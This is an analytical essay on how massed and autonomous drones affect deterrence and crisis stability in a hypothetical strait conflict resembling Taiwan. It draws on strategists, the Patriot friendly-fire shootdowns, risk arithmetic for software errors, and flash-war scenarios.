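The American strategist T. X. Hammes made an early case for numbers. Hammes (2014), in *Future War*, urged the United States to move from weapons that are "few and exquisite" to ones that are "small, many and smart". An explorer with a six-shooter, he points out, is in deep trouble once more than six men with spears attack. Applied to the strait, the argument runs:

1. The neighbour will invade only if it expects to land enough troops to win.
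2. The troops must cross in a limited number of large ships, which cheap weapons can sink.
3. If the defender keeps thousands of weapons in hundreds of places, enough of them will survive a surprise attack.
4. The neighbour therefore cannot expect to win even by striking first, and the defender has no need to strike early.

The first two premises concern whether F is below W for the neighbour. If F is not below W, the neighbour attacks regardless of what it expects the defender to do. Ellsberg warned against taking it for granted that F is below W, even between nuclear powers. The third premise corresponds to the dispersal row of the table.

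Weapons able to sink a fleet in the strait may also be able to sink it in port before a war begins. Sacks draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that a state can make itself safer without endangering others if defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Jervis called the situation "doubly dangerous" when the two look alike and the attacker has the advantage. Sacks thinks secrecy about autonomous weapons pushes the United States and China towards this situation, because neither can tell whether the other's weapons are meant for attack or defence.

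A defender can reassure its opponent by limiting the range of its drones. A drone boat with fuel for 60 kilometres, launched from the eastern shore of a strait 150 kilometres wide, can attack approaching landing ships but cannot reach the harbours they sail from. The defender then gives up the chance to hit the ships while they are packed together in port. The reassurance is also imperfect, because fitting a bigger fuel tank is not hard. Even so, the argument for denial is strongest for short-range weapons scattered along a coast, and it weakens as buyers ask for more range. The United States has the strongest reasons to ask for more range because it has to bring its drones from far away.

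### The case for a few superior weapons

Another objection is that cheap weapons do not frighten an enemy enough. In *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own* (2024), Montgomery, Sharp and Hacker of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington research institute, base their case on "virtual attrition", the strength an enemy loses through its own precautions. In the 1991 Gulf War, they write, the hunt for Iraq's Scud missiles kept the launch crews in hiding and halved the number of launches. In 1999 NATO failed to destroy many of Serbia's mobile air-defence launchers, but the Serbs kept them hidden and their radars off.

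An expensive missile that can get through defences and hit a valuable target forces the enemy to protect everything within its reach. Cheap drones usually lack the speed, stealth, range and striking power to do the same. Montgomery and colleagues cite Israel's defeat of a massed Iranian drone attack in April 2024. By contrast, they credit Ukraine's small stock of Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles with pushing part of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of Crimea.

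Neither example is conclusive for Taiwan. Iran's drones had to fly about 1,000 kilometres or more, while a landing fleet would come within a few dozen kilometres of its attackers. Ukraine's explosive boats were also attacking the Black Sea Fleet, so missiles were not solely responsible for Ukraine's success against it. Montgomery and colleagues also concede that cheap weapons can cause virtual attrition and could serve as the short-range layer of a force that disrupts an invasion's front-line units, and denial by dispersed mass requires little more than that.

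Montgomery and colleagues argue that missiles able to reach well-defended targets deep in mainland China would help the United States deter or win a war, but they do not address crisis stability. Such missiles make striking first more attractive to the United States and waiting more dangerous for China. In the first-strike model, the qualities that make the missiles frightening therefore also make both sides readier to strike first. Montgomery and colleagues would conceal the missiles, for instance on submarines, which would make them harder for China to target in a first strike but would not ease China's fear of an American one.

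### Deterrence by detection

Another argument that drones can be stabilising relies on unarmed ones. *Deterrence by Detection* (Mahnken, Sharp and Kim, 2020), also written at CSBA, argues that constant surveillance by drones the aggressor can see can deter a fait accompli, a quick seizure of territory that other countries notice too late to prevent. The drones take away the concealment an aggressor needs and let the defender publish what they record. Even uncertain detection can deter if it is likely enough to raise doubts among the leaders planning the attack.

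The proposal calls for 92 aircraft, half in the western Pacific and half in Europe, at an operating cost of about $1.4 billion a year. These are large existing types such as the MQ-9 Reaper, not attritable drones. Operating one for a year costs about as much as buying 500 vehicles at the average price in Taiwan's June plan. Mahnken and colleagues expect smaller aircraft to take on more of the work as their range and endurance improve.

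In the first-strike model, surveillance mainly affects p. A government that can see that the harbours across the water are quiet does not have to guess whether an invasion is coming. Warning also reduces the advantage of a surprise attack, because it gives the defender time to disperse its forces.

Critics reply that exposure does not stop a determined aggressor. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 even though American officials had released satellite photographs and declassified intelligence about the build-up in the preceding weeks, and newspapers had printed the likely invasion routes. Trachtenberg (2023), in *The Fallacy of “Deterrence by Detection”*, treats this as a plain failure of deterrence by detection. He also cites the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Exposing it did not stop the Soviet Union from cheating.

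Ukraine is strong evidence against relying on publicity alone, but weaker evidence against the CSBA proposal, in which warning gives allied forces time to gather and defeat the attack. President Biden had said that he would not send American troops to fight in Ukraine, so Russia lost surprise but did not face the force that warning was supposed to bring. Detection therefore supports denial but cannot replace it. *Bad Idea*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), comes close to this position. It accepts that deterrence is impossible without detection, but argues that the larger gap is in the will to respond.

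The two institutes also disagree about what happens when somebody shoots at the drones. Mahnken and colleagues think an attack would be evidence of aggressive intent, while CSIS expects that the country flying them close to a border would probably get the blame. Much depends on whether leaders show restraint after losing a drone, which researchers have tested in experiments. *Extending Deterrence by Detection* (Sharp, Mahnken and Sadov, 2023) proposes flying the drones jointly with other countries in the region, which might at least make it harder for Beijing to dismiss the pictures as American fabrications.

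Constant surveillance may also create a new source of alarm. Leaders used to a live picture of a neighbour's ports may panic when it cuts out, although the cause could be a storm or a broken relay. Hersman, Younis and colleagues raise the general worry in *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, where they ask whether information dominance can be "too much of a good thing".

### Striking first at machine speed

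Horowitz made the best-known opposing argument in "When Speed Kills" (2019). GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises a talk in which he traced the effects of autonomous weapons to two properties, faster operations and less human control over choices on the battlefield. The argument about speed is that machines can coordinate an attack faster than people can organise a defence, so the side that moves first may destroy much of its opponent's force before the opponent's leaders have met. Because both sides know this, each has a reason to go first and to hand decisions to machines to avoid going second. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, an account of a seminar he gave, Horowitz warned that machine speed can bring quicker defeat as well as quicker victory, and that fear of defeat could lead nuclear-armed governments to automate a first strike.

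Burgess Laird applied this reasoning to a confrontation between the United States and Russia in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). Laird expects fear of a sudden, crippling attack to create pressure to strike first, and expects the fighting to move too fast for leaders to control. American officers want to act faster than an enemy can decide. That may be sensible against Iraq or Serbia, but a nuclear-armed enemy that cannot keep up may resort to nuclear weapons.

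Laird's most concrete scenario takes place around 2030, after Russia has invaded the Baltic region. NATO sends swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast, as part of a conventional campaign to drive the invaders out. Russia also relies on these networks to protect and direct its nuclear forces. It could mistake the attack for the start of a disarming strike and use nuclear weapons while it still can. Every swarm hits the target its commander chose, so the danger is inadvertent escalation caused by Russia misreading the attack. A similar misreading could happen around Taiwan if China directs conventional and nuclear missiles through shared command posts.

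An obvious weakness of the argument about speed is that most cheap drones are slow. At 180 kilometres an hour, a one-way drone needs 50 minutes to cross the invented strait. A boat at 40 knots needs two hours, and a ballistic missile only a few minutes. Software shortens the planning and coordination of an attack, but not the drones' flight time. If missiles already threaten every airfield on both shores, slow drones may add little to the fear of a sudden attack.

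An attacker can get round this by hiding drones near their targets beforehand, as Ukraine did in Operation Spiderweb. The objection to the claim that drones encourage a first strike therefore holds for boats waiting in fishing harbours, but not for drones in containers near an enemy's air bases. Horowitz has since argued that speed can also be stabilising, because software that recognises a missile launch sooner gives a leader longer to think, and a leader with more time is less likely to fire at a false alarm (Horowitz 2026).

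### Launch sites and links

The eastern state kept all its boats in four harbours, which gave it a reason to launch them before its neighbour struck. Strategists call this pressure "use it or lose it". Reliance on radio links adds to the pressure, because a commander who expects jamming within the hour has a reason to launch while the drones can still receive orders.

A commander might feel pressure to use attritable drones before losing them if the drones needed to stop an invasion sat in a few depots, even though nobody would start a war to save one machine worth $31,000. Peacetime armies like depots because they are easier to guard and maintain than sheds in 200 villages. A government can therefore buy enormous numbers of drones without getting any of the stability that dispersal brings.

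Scattering the force protects the drones but makes their communications more vulnerable, because 200 sites need 200 connections and an enemy can locate a radio when it transmits. The government could authorise local officers in advance to launch if they lose contact. That removes the pressure to act before the jamming starts, but it also lets 200 people start a war by mistake. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of launching wrongly during a crisis, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is about 18 per cent. Ellsberg listed unauthorised action by subordinates among the reasons the risk of attack never falls to zero, and the neighbour has to count these officers when it estimates p.

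A single mistaken launch is much smaller than an all-out attack, but the neighbour may not be able to tell them apart in the first few minutes. Narrower instructions would make such a launch less likely. For example, if local officers are allowed to attack only ships that have come within ten kilometres of the beach, they are much less likely to send boats into the middle of the strait because of a false rumour of war.

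### Threats that risk no lives

Deterrence also depends on convincing the other side that a threat is serious. The traditional view is that a convincing signal requires a sacrifice or risk that a bluffing government would not accept. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of an army that burns the bridge behind it, giving up its means of retreat. Sacks cites the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who compared troops stationed abroad to a plate-glass window that an invader has to smash. American soldiers in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but their deaths would have brought the United States into the war.

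Drones seem to remove the danger to the side that sends them. *Blood and Robots* (Gartzke 2019) observes that a growing number of actors can inflict harm with little prospect of suffering any. If a government can send drones without endangering its own people, its threat to send them is weak evidence of how much it cares about the dispute.

*Deterrence in the Drone Age* (Zegart, 2014) draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Zegart argues that sending soldiers shows a government is willing to start a fight, but voters may turn against the war when the soldiers begin to die. A government can keep drones flying "all day long, with no risk to me", so the enemy has less reason to hope that the government will give up. Her later article, *Cheap fights, credible threats*, adds a survey of 259 foreign military officers, which found costly signals less credible than theorists had assumed.

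The historical evidence for the traditional view is thin. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued in *Cheap Threats* that American attempts to force other states to change course succeeded 55 per cent of the time during the Cold War and only 25 per cent afterwards, when the United States could use force with less sacrifice. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, points out that these figures rest on 19 cases, too few to rule out chance. He also disputes three of the Cold War successes, including a nuclear threat to China in 1953 that may never have reached Beijing. If those three are counted as failures, the Cold War rate falls to 27 per cent.

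Sechser argues that the threats failed because using force was still too great a burden. In 2011, Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, readily believed that the United States would bomb, but he also knew that it would not send an army, because President Obama had said so.

According to Stanford University's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, Zegart's claim is about states with armed drones facing opponents that have none. In a conflict over Taiwan, the opponent would be China, which has plenty of them and can attack the bases and factories that would sustain an American drone campaign. Beijing may believe that Washington would send drones but be unsure what Washington would do when they ran out. If drones replace American crews near the strait, they may also remove Snyder's window, since China could destroy a hundred of them without killing anyone.

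Threats need a matching reassurance, because an opponent who expects an attack either way has no reason to hold back. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists such reassurance among the conditions for deterrence. Drones may be poorly suited to providing it. Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021) quotes counterterrorism research that found armed drones do heavy damage to terrorists but make it harder to send clear threats and believable promises of restraint.

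Autonomous weapons may also misread an enemy's attempt to de-escalate. Laird imagines an enemy who slows its operations to make room for talks, while machines programmed to exploit every opportunity treat the lull as a chance to advance. Human officers misread pauses too. Programmers could make the machines stop whenever the enemy does, but an enemy who knew of that rule could fake a pause to regroup. If the machines instead depend on headquarters to order them to stop for a real pause, jamming may block the order.

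The Chinese and US governments may not agree on what counts as a signal. According to Sacks, Chinese military writers count limited attacks as a way to deter an opponent. China might shoot down a few drones as a warning, and the United States might interpret this as the start of a war.

### Finding submarines

Ballistic-missile submarines are valuable as a second-strike force because they are so hard to find. Undersea drones could in principle find them, but the number needed depends on the area to be watched. If one drone can detect a quiet submarine 5 kilometres away, it covers a circle of about 79 square kilometres. Continuously watching a million square kilometres, less than a third of the South China Sea, would then take about 12,700 drones. The number rises to about 15,400 if the circles overlap enough to leave no gaps, and it triples if two thirds of the fleet is always in transit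 or under repair.

The result depends heavily on the assumed radius. At 10 kilometres the basic figure falls to about 3,200, while at 500 metres it rises to 1.3 million. A narrow passage is far easier to watch. Twenty vehicles in a line, each covering 10 kilometres, could watch a strait 200 kilometres wide. Even with a radius of 500 metres, the line would need only 200 vehicles.

A submarine detected at a chokepoint can soon be lost, however, unless a drone trails it from there. At 10 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 240 kilometres of the chokepoint a day later, and searching that circle would take some 2,300 vehicles. Horowitz doubts that small vehicles will be able to trail submarines soon (Horowitz 2026). They would have to be quiet, carry enough power to stay with the submarine, and report its position through seawater, which blocks most radio signals. He thinks that even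 watching the known passages that British and Chinese submarines use would require better batteries, smaller electronics and better AI.

Mobile missile launchers on land raise the same issue. A drone may spot one, but if a strike takes 30 minutes to arrive, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour may be 20 kilometres away by then. An attacker attempting a disarming strike would have to solve this problem for every launcher at once while the other side was trying to hide them.

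So a disarming strike that relies on drones looks far off. Governments may fear one much sooner, because they cannot be sure what is following their submarines. In the first-strike model, that fear makes S worse for the submarines' owner and lowers its threshold. The owner can send ships to sweep the passages for drones, but in a crisis this would mean a fight around the forces that both sides most need to leave alone.

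### Confidence in retaliation

Horowitz argues that a government's willingness to automate its nuclear forces depends mainly on how sure it feels of its second-strike force. A government that is certain it could retaliate has little to gain from letting unreliable software run its early warning or from putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft, but one that fears a disarming attack may accept those risks because losing its ability to retaliate looks worse. Horowitz names North Korea and Pakistan as states that might be tempted. Russia, which relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's, has announced a nuclear-armed undersea drone called Poseidon. The United States, by contrast, planned for a crew aboard its nuclear-capable B-21 bomber.

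Horowitz expects people to trust a new military technology too much at first, too little after it disappoints them, and roughly the right amount after long experience. The early period is the most dangerous for stability. An admiral who overrates a new tracking system may believe it has found every enemy submarine and take risks in a crisis that the system's actual performance would not justify.

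One difficulty is that a government's confidence depends partly on what its rival buys. If the United States and Taiwan fill the surrounding seas with undersea vehicles to stop an invasion, China may grow less sure of its submarines and, by Horowitz's own reasoning, more willing to automate. This does not refute the argument, but it suggests that buyers should treat some drones as more dangerous than others. A vehicle that can follow a submarine out to sea might threaten a rival's nuclear weapons in a way that a short-range boat in a fishing harbour does not.

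Secure nuclear forces would not prevent a conventional war over Taiwan. If two governments both trust their ability to retaliate, they have less reason to fear that such a war would turn nuclear, so one of them might be more willing to start it.

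## How machine errors and machine speed could widen a fight

In Ellsberg's model, a leader decides to attack. But a fight can also start or spread because a weapon attacks a target nobody chose, or because two sides' weapons respond to each other before anyone in authority knows shooting has begun. Researchers studied similar failures in power stations and aircraft for decades before anyone applied their ideas to autonomous weapons.

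### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that serious accidents are inevitable, though perhaps rare, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee. Tight coupling means a failure spreads from one part to the next before people can step in.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) retells Perrow's main example, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A seal leaked, and moisture got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that showed its position. A pressure-release valve then opened as designed but stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators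 needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the one that was stuck open.

A drone force is complex because its sensors, recognition software, radio relays and command posts all depend on one another's data. These parts are less tightly coupled if orders require a person to approve each attack, because the pause gives someone a chance to notice a fault. Scharre measures the danger by "damage potential", the harm a failing weapon could do before someone corrects it. He compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew has picked, while the Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. The same recognition fault would therefore be much more likely to lead the Harpy to a wrong target.

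A Harpy is a one-way drone, so it can make only one wrong attack, whereas a reusable drone with the same fault could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles. A single cheap one-way drone is fairly safe by this measure, but a commander who launches a thousand with the same fault risks up to a thousand wrong attacks.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-documented accidents with a highly automated weapon involve the American Patriot air-defence system. Its automatic mode, unlike its semi-automatic mode, does not require an operator to authorise each shot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, thought its software handled unusual or ambiguous cases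 too poorly for that setting.

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait and killed both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado's flight path as it descended towards its base met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The battery sent an electronic identification query and got no answer. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

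The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still coming from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They also lacked the codes for a second way of identifying friendly aircraft. According to Scharre, the system was in semi-autonomous mode, which means a human approved the shot.

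After this loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley believes that it looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to the nearby aircraft.

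Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the crews. For the Tornado, the British board listed eight contributory factors, while *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence. For the F/A-18, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that a military investigation attributed the loss to operators at two batteries, a finding that took more than 20 months to reach the public. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

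The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that operators needed more control over the Patriot system. It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Automation that would help against a heavy missile attack was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

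### Organisations with few accidents

The Patriot cases only partly fit Perrow's theory. It took several faults together to destroy the Tornado, but Perrow stressed combinations of failures that nobody could foresee. The identification equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises, as the Defense Science Board noted with some exasperation, and Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 working paper. A senior member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

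A rival school of research argues that well-run organisations can operate dangerous technology with very few accidents. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes the school's main evidence, which is the excellent safety records of the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines. These organisations defer to whoever has the relevant expertise, study their failures, and shift authority up or down the chain of command as the situation requires. Some scholars propose them as a model for managing autonomous weapons.

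This model may be hard to copy in an attritable force. A carrier's crew can practise with the same equipment for months, and people who notice a fault usually survive to report it. A one-way drone destroys itself along with much of the evidence of what it did. A force that replaces its drones and updates their software every few weeks also gives its operators less time to learn how the drones fail.

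Experienced crews make mistakes in combat too. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, escorting an American carrier in the Red Sea, shot down one of the carrier's F/A-18s and nearly hit another. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, this happened seven days after the carrier group entered the Red Sea and shortly after Yemen's Houthi forces had fired drones and cruise missiles at the group. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, quotes a preliminary military assessment that an American F-16 went down near the strait on 4 December 2026 after "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. That incident also followed drone and missile threats, in this case from Iran. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, notes that Kuwaiti air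 defences shot down three American F-15Es in March.

These cases suggest that large numbers of cheap drones pose an indirect danger, because tired crews defending against them may also shoot at other aircraft. In none of these cases is a drone known to have chosen the wrong target.

*Machine Failing* argues that both theories are too narrow for weapons that depend heavily on software, and looks for causes in how armed forces buy systems and develop their code. The US Navy's drone-boat tests support this. In a July 2025 test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and fell back into the water. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), this was probably the first high-profile accident of its kind. A few weeks earlier, a drone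 boat suddenly accelerated while being towed and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the water.

Reuters obtained videos of the collision and, citing one unnamed person, reported that both accidents combined human error with software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The two boats in the collision came from rival firms, Saronic and BlackSea, and a third firm, L3Harris, supplied software to control some of the vessels. The Pentagon then paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. The tests did not involve weapons choosing targets, and finding faults is one purpose of testing. But a massed force also requires combining different firms' products, and each new combination can fail in ways that none of the firms saw when testing alone.

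### The arithmetic of scale

A small error rate can produce frequent accidents in a large force. Suppose 1,000 armed drones patrol the invented strait with permission to attack without asking. Each meets two ambiguous contacts a day, such as a ferry with its transponder off, and the software wrongly attacks one contact in every 100,000. All three numbers are invented. Over 30 days,

1,000 × 2 × 30 = 60,000 contacts

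60,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.6 expected wrongful attacks

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack during the month is about 1 − e^−0.6, or 45 per cent. With 10,000 drones, the expected number rises to six, and at least one is almost certain.

Cutting the monthly risk for 1,000 drones to 5 per cent would require an error rate of about one in 1.2 million contacts. Demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3.5 million test contacts without an error. The test contacts would also have to resemble those the drones later meet.

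Patriot's performance can look excellent or terrible, depending on what its two shootdowns of friendly aircraft are compared with. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units. If every unit had seen every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and the shootdowns would amount to less than one per million. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory instead calculated that they made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, a rate it called unacceptable. The figures differ so much because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The imbalance would be greater still in the strait before an invasion, when no contact would yet be part of an attack and every attack by a drone would therefore be a mistake.

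CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* argues that common fears about these weapons overstate the risk of friendly fire and civilian deaths, because armed forces use weapons as part of a larger process. Such a process can lower the risk. If the commander gives only 50 of the 1,000 drones permission to attack by themselves, the monthly risk falls to about 3 per cent. If all 1,000 have permission but an operator catches nine in ten errors, it is about 6 per cent. These benefits depend on working radio links and attentive operators, and automation bias can make operators less attentive. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was also part of a larger process, but was barely connected to the rest of it.

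### Identical software and spoofing

The 45 per cent figure assumes that each drone errs independently, but drones that run the same software do not. If a certain combination of low sun and wet paint makes one of them mistake a ferry for a landing ship, the others will probably make the same mistake, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

Suppose instead that the software contains one serious flaw. The conditions that trigger it have a 1 per cent chance of occurring during the month, and if they do, 60 drones attack wrongly. The expected number of wrongful attacks is still 0.6, but the chance of a month without one rises from 55 to 99 per cent, so the force looks much safer in tests and on patrol. If an accident does happen, it is 60 times as large. The neighbour might accept an apology for one damaged ferry, but 60 attacks in an hour would look like the start of a war.

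Eight American F-22 fighters came close to such a disaster on their first deployment to the Pacific, when their computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line, Scharre recounts. The line's position was well known, but testing had not revealed its effect on the software. Flaws are also hard to eliminate by inspection. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. At those lower rates, a program of 20 million lines, about the size of the F-35 fighter's, would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would be harmless.

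Scharre argues that people provide some protection because they make different mistakes, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to misjudge the same object in the same way at the same moment. The contrast with machines is real but easy to exaggerate, because soldiers also share doctrine and training. Patriot crews, for example, had all learned to trust the same computer.

Buyers could equip different drones with recognition programs from different suppliers, so that one flaw would affect only part of the force. This would cost more and make it harder for the drones to work together, and it would help less if all the suppliers trained their programs on the same pictures of Chinese ships. A simpler precaution is to limit how many drones of one type may attack autonomously at the same time, because Scharre measures danger across the whole active fleet.

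An enemy can trigger a shared flaw deliberately. One method is spoofing, which means feeding a system false data, such as a fake navigation signal or a radar echo that imitates a warship. Scharre also describes "behavioral hacking", in which an enemy learns how a machine responds and exploits the pattern. If the neighbour discovers that a particular arrangement of metal reflectors makes a barge look like a landing ship, the 1 per cent chance in the example no longer applies, because the neighbour can choose when to trigger the error. It might want the other side to waste its drones on barges, or to sink a civilian vessel and give it an excuse for war. A third party might also want to start a fight between the two states.

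Spoofing is difficult if the enemy cannot study the software, and a failed attempt may reveal the flaw to the defender. Cruder interference doesn't require such study and can still have serious effects. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Latvijas gaisa telpā sabiedroto iznīcinātāji notrieca ārvalstu bezpilota lidaparātu* reported in June 2026 that NATO fighters had shot down a foreign drone over eastern Latvia, and blamed Russian electronic warfare for sending it there. By this account, interference in one country's war led an alliance outside that war to open fire.

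### A flash war in the strait

A "flash war" is a fight in which two sides' automatic responses provoke each other faster than commanders can follow. Suppose that one night both states have armed drone boats near the middle of the invented strait, a few kilometres apart. Each side's boats have instructions to defend themselves and one another, but neither government wants to fight.

1. At the start, an eastern boat's receiver mistakes the navigation radar of a western boat for missile guidance. The eastern boat jams it.
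2. Two seconds later, the western boat's software classes the jamming as the beginning of an attack. It alerts 11 other boats, and all 12 turn on their targeting radars.
3. After five seconds, the eastern boats have detected the 12 radars. This meets their rule for self-defence, and they fire short-range missiles.
4. After 20 seconds, four western boats are sinking and the other eight are shooting back.
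5. After a minute, automatic launchers on both coasts send one-way drones towards the places the shots came from.
6. After three minutes, duty officers on both shores receive their first report. Each side's log begins with a hostile act by the other.

Each rule seems reasonable alone, but the programmers could not test how the two sets of rules would interact, because neither state shares its code with its enemy. The duty officers are in a similar position to the operators at Three Mile Island, but they also have to consider that the other side may really be attacking.

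A person between an alarm and the response can stop a machine error from escalating a fight, but only if that person has the time and independence to doubt the alarm. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction because he thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense. He was right, since the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. People don't always use their judgment, however. Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, describes how American officers went ahead with a missile test during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis because they followed existing instructions without asking whether the crisis had changed anything.

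CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* doubts that flash wars are likely, though it puts the probability above zero. It objects that writers have supported the idea with literature reviews and scenarios but have not tested it. It expects senior leaders to keep humans in the loop during a crisis, and it argues that software trained on past events would tend to treat extra reconnaissance flights as routine, because wars are rare.

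These are good reasons to think that software advising a president would not start a war by itself. They apply less well to a boat that follows a fixed rule about targeting radars and doesn't estimate how likely war is. Even if leaders make every major decision themselves, the boats' actions can leave them with much worse choices. In a RAND wargame, machine speed led to inadvertent escalation, although the players were not facing a real war.

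### The stock-market comparison

The term "flash war" recalls the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 10 per cent within minutes. According to American regulators, an automated program carried out in 20 minutes a large sale that would normally take several hours. High-frequency trading programs reacted to the sale and to one another, and prices collapsed. Some researchers dispute this account. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said the trader's conduct was significantly responsible for the conditions behind the crash. The crash may therefore have involved deliberate interference as well as accidental interaction between machines.

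The comparison with trading supports the idea that competing programs, written in secret from one another, can produce a result that none of their owners wanted. It also shows that such events can recur after people know about them. Regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price falls too fast, and these tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015.

Markets can use circuit breakers because everyone who trades accepts a common authority. Scharre and Johnson both point out that states at war have no such authority. Exchanges were also able to cancel thousands of trades after the 2010 crash, but a military cannot undo the sinking of a boat. Two rivals could agree in advance that their boats would stop firing after a certain number of shots. But each would have to trust the other's software to stop too, and the side that stopped first might lose its boats.

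Distance makes war slower than trading. The one-way drones launched from the coasts need 25 minutes to reach the middle of the strait. The duty officers learn of the fight two minutes after the launch, so if their links work, they have time to recall the drones and contact the other side. By then the fast part of the fight has destroyed some uncrewed boats. If the links are jammed, or if the automatic rules also release ballistic missiles, the officers lose most of that opportunity to intervene. Governments can preserve it by letting machines defend themselves at close range while requiring a human order for anything that could reach the other shore.

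### Why no such war has happened

No public record shows an accident with an autonomous weapon starting a war, partly because states have used few weapons that choose their own targets and have seldom put them close to a rival's forces during a crisis. Patriot and similar systems mostly defend an area during wars that have already begun. The aircraft they hit by mistake have often belonged to allies, who accept an explanation more readily than an enemy would. People could also stop the systems after an error. After Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down a second aircraft, the US Air Force required them to get its permission before firing, and they did not fire again during the invasion.

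Governments can also decide not to escalate after an accident. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried the highly automated Aegis system, but its crew decided to fire. Iran did not widen the war in response, but it was exhausted after almost eight years of fighting Iraq. A government at the start of a crisis over Taiwan might react differently.

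Secrecy makes the record of past incidents less useful. A government whose drone sinks the wrong vessel may blame a human operator, deny responsibility or call the attack intentional, and the wreckage will seldom show what caused the attack. An autonomous weapon may therefore already have made a fight worse without anyone outside the armed forces knowing.

There are also very few relevant cases. Suppose, generously, that both sides had deployed large numbers of armed autonomous drones in 20 crises, and that none had led to an accidental war. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, a statistician could not rule out a risk of nearly 14 per cent in each crisis, assuming the crises were independent and equally risky.

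## Experiments on reactions to the loss of a drone

Crises between states with large drone forces are too rare to study statistically, but researchers can present people with a hypothetical crisis and observe how they respond. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg has done this most thoroughly. He wanted to know why Russia barely reacted when Turkey shot down a Russian drone in 2015 but retaliated when Turkey shot down a crewed jet a month later, and whether other governments would react the same way.

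### Remote-controlled restraint

Lin-Greenberg's theory of "remote-controlled restraint", set out in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), holds that leaders send drones more readily than crews because nobody aboard can die. This worries most critics of drones, but Lin-Greenberg argues that the same fact makes leaders less inclined to retaliate when an enemy shoots one down.

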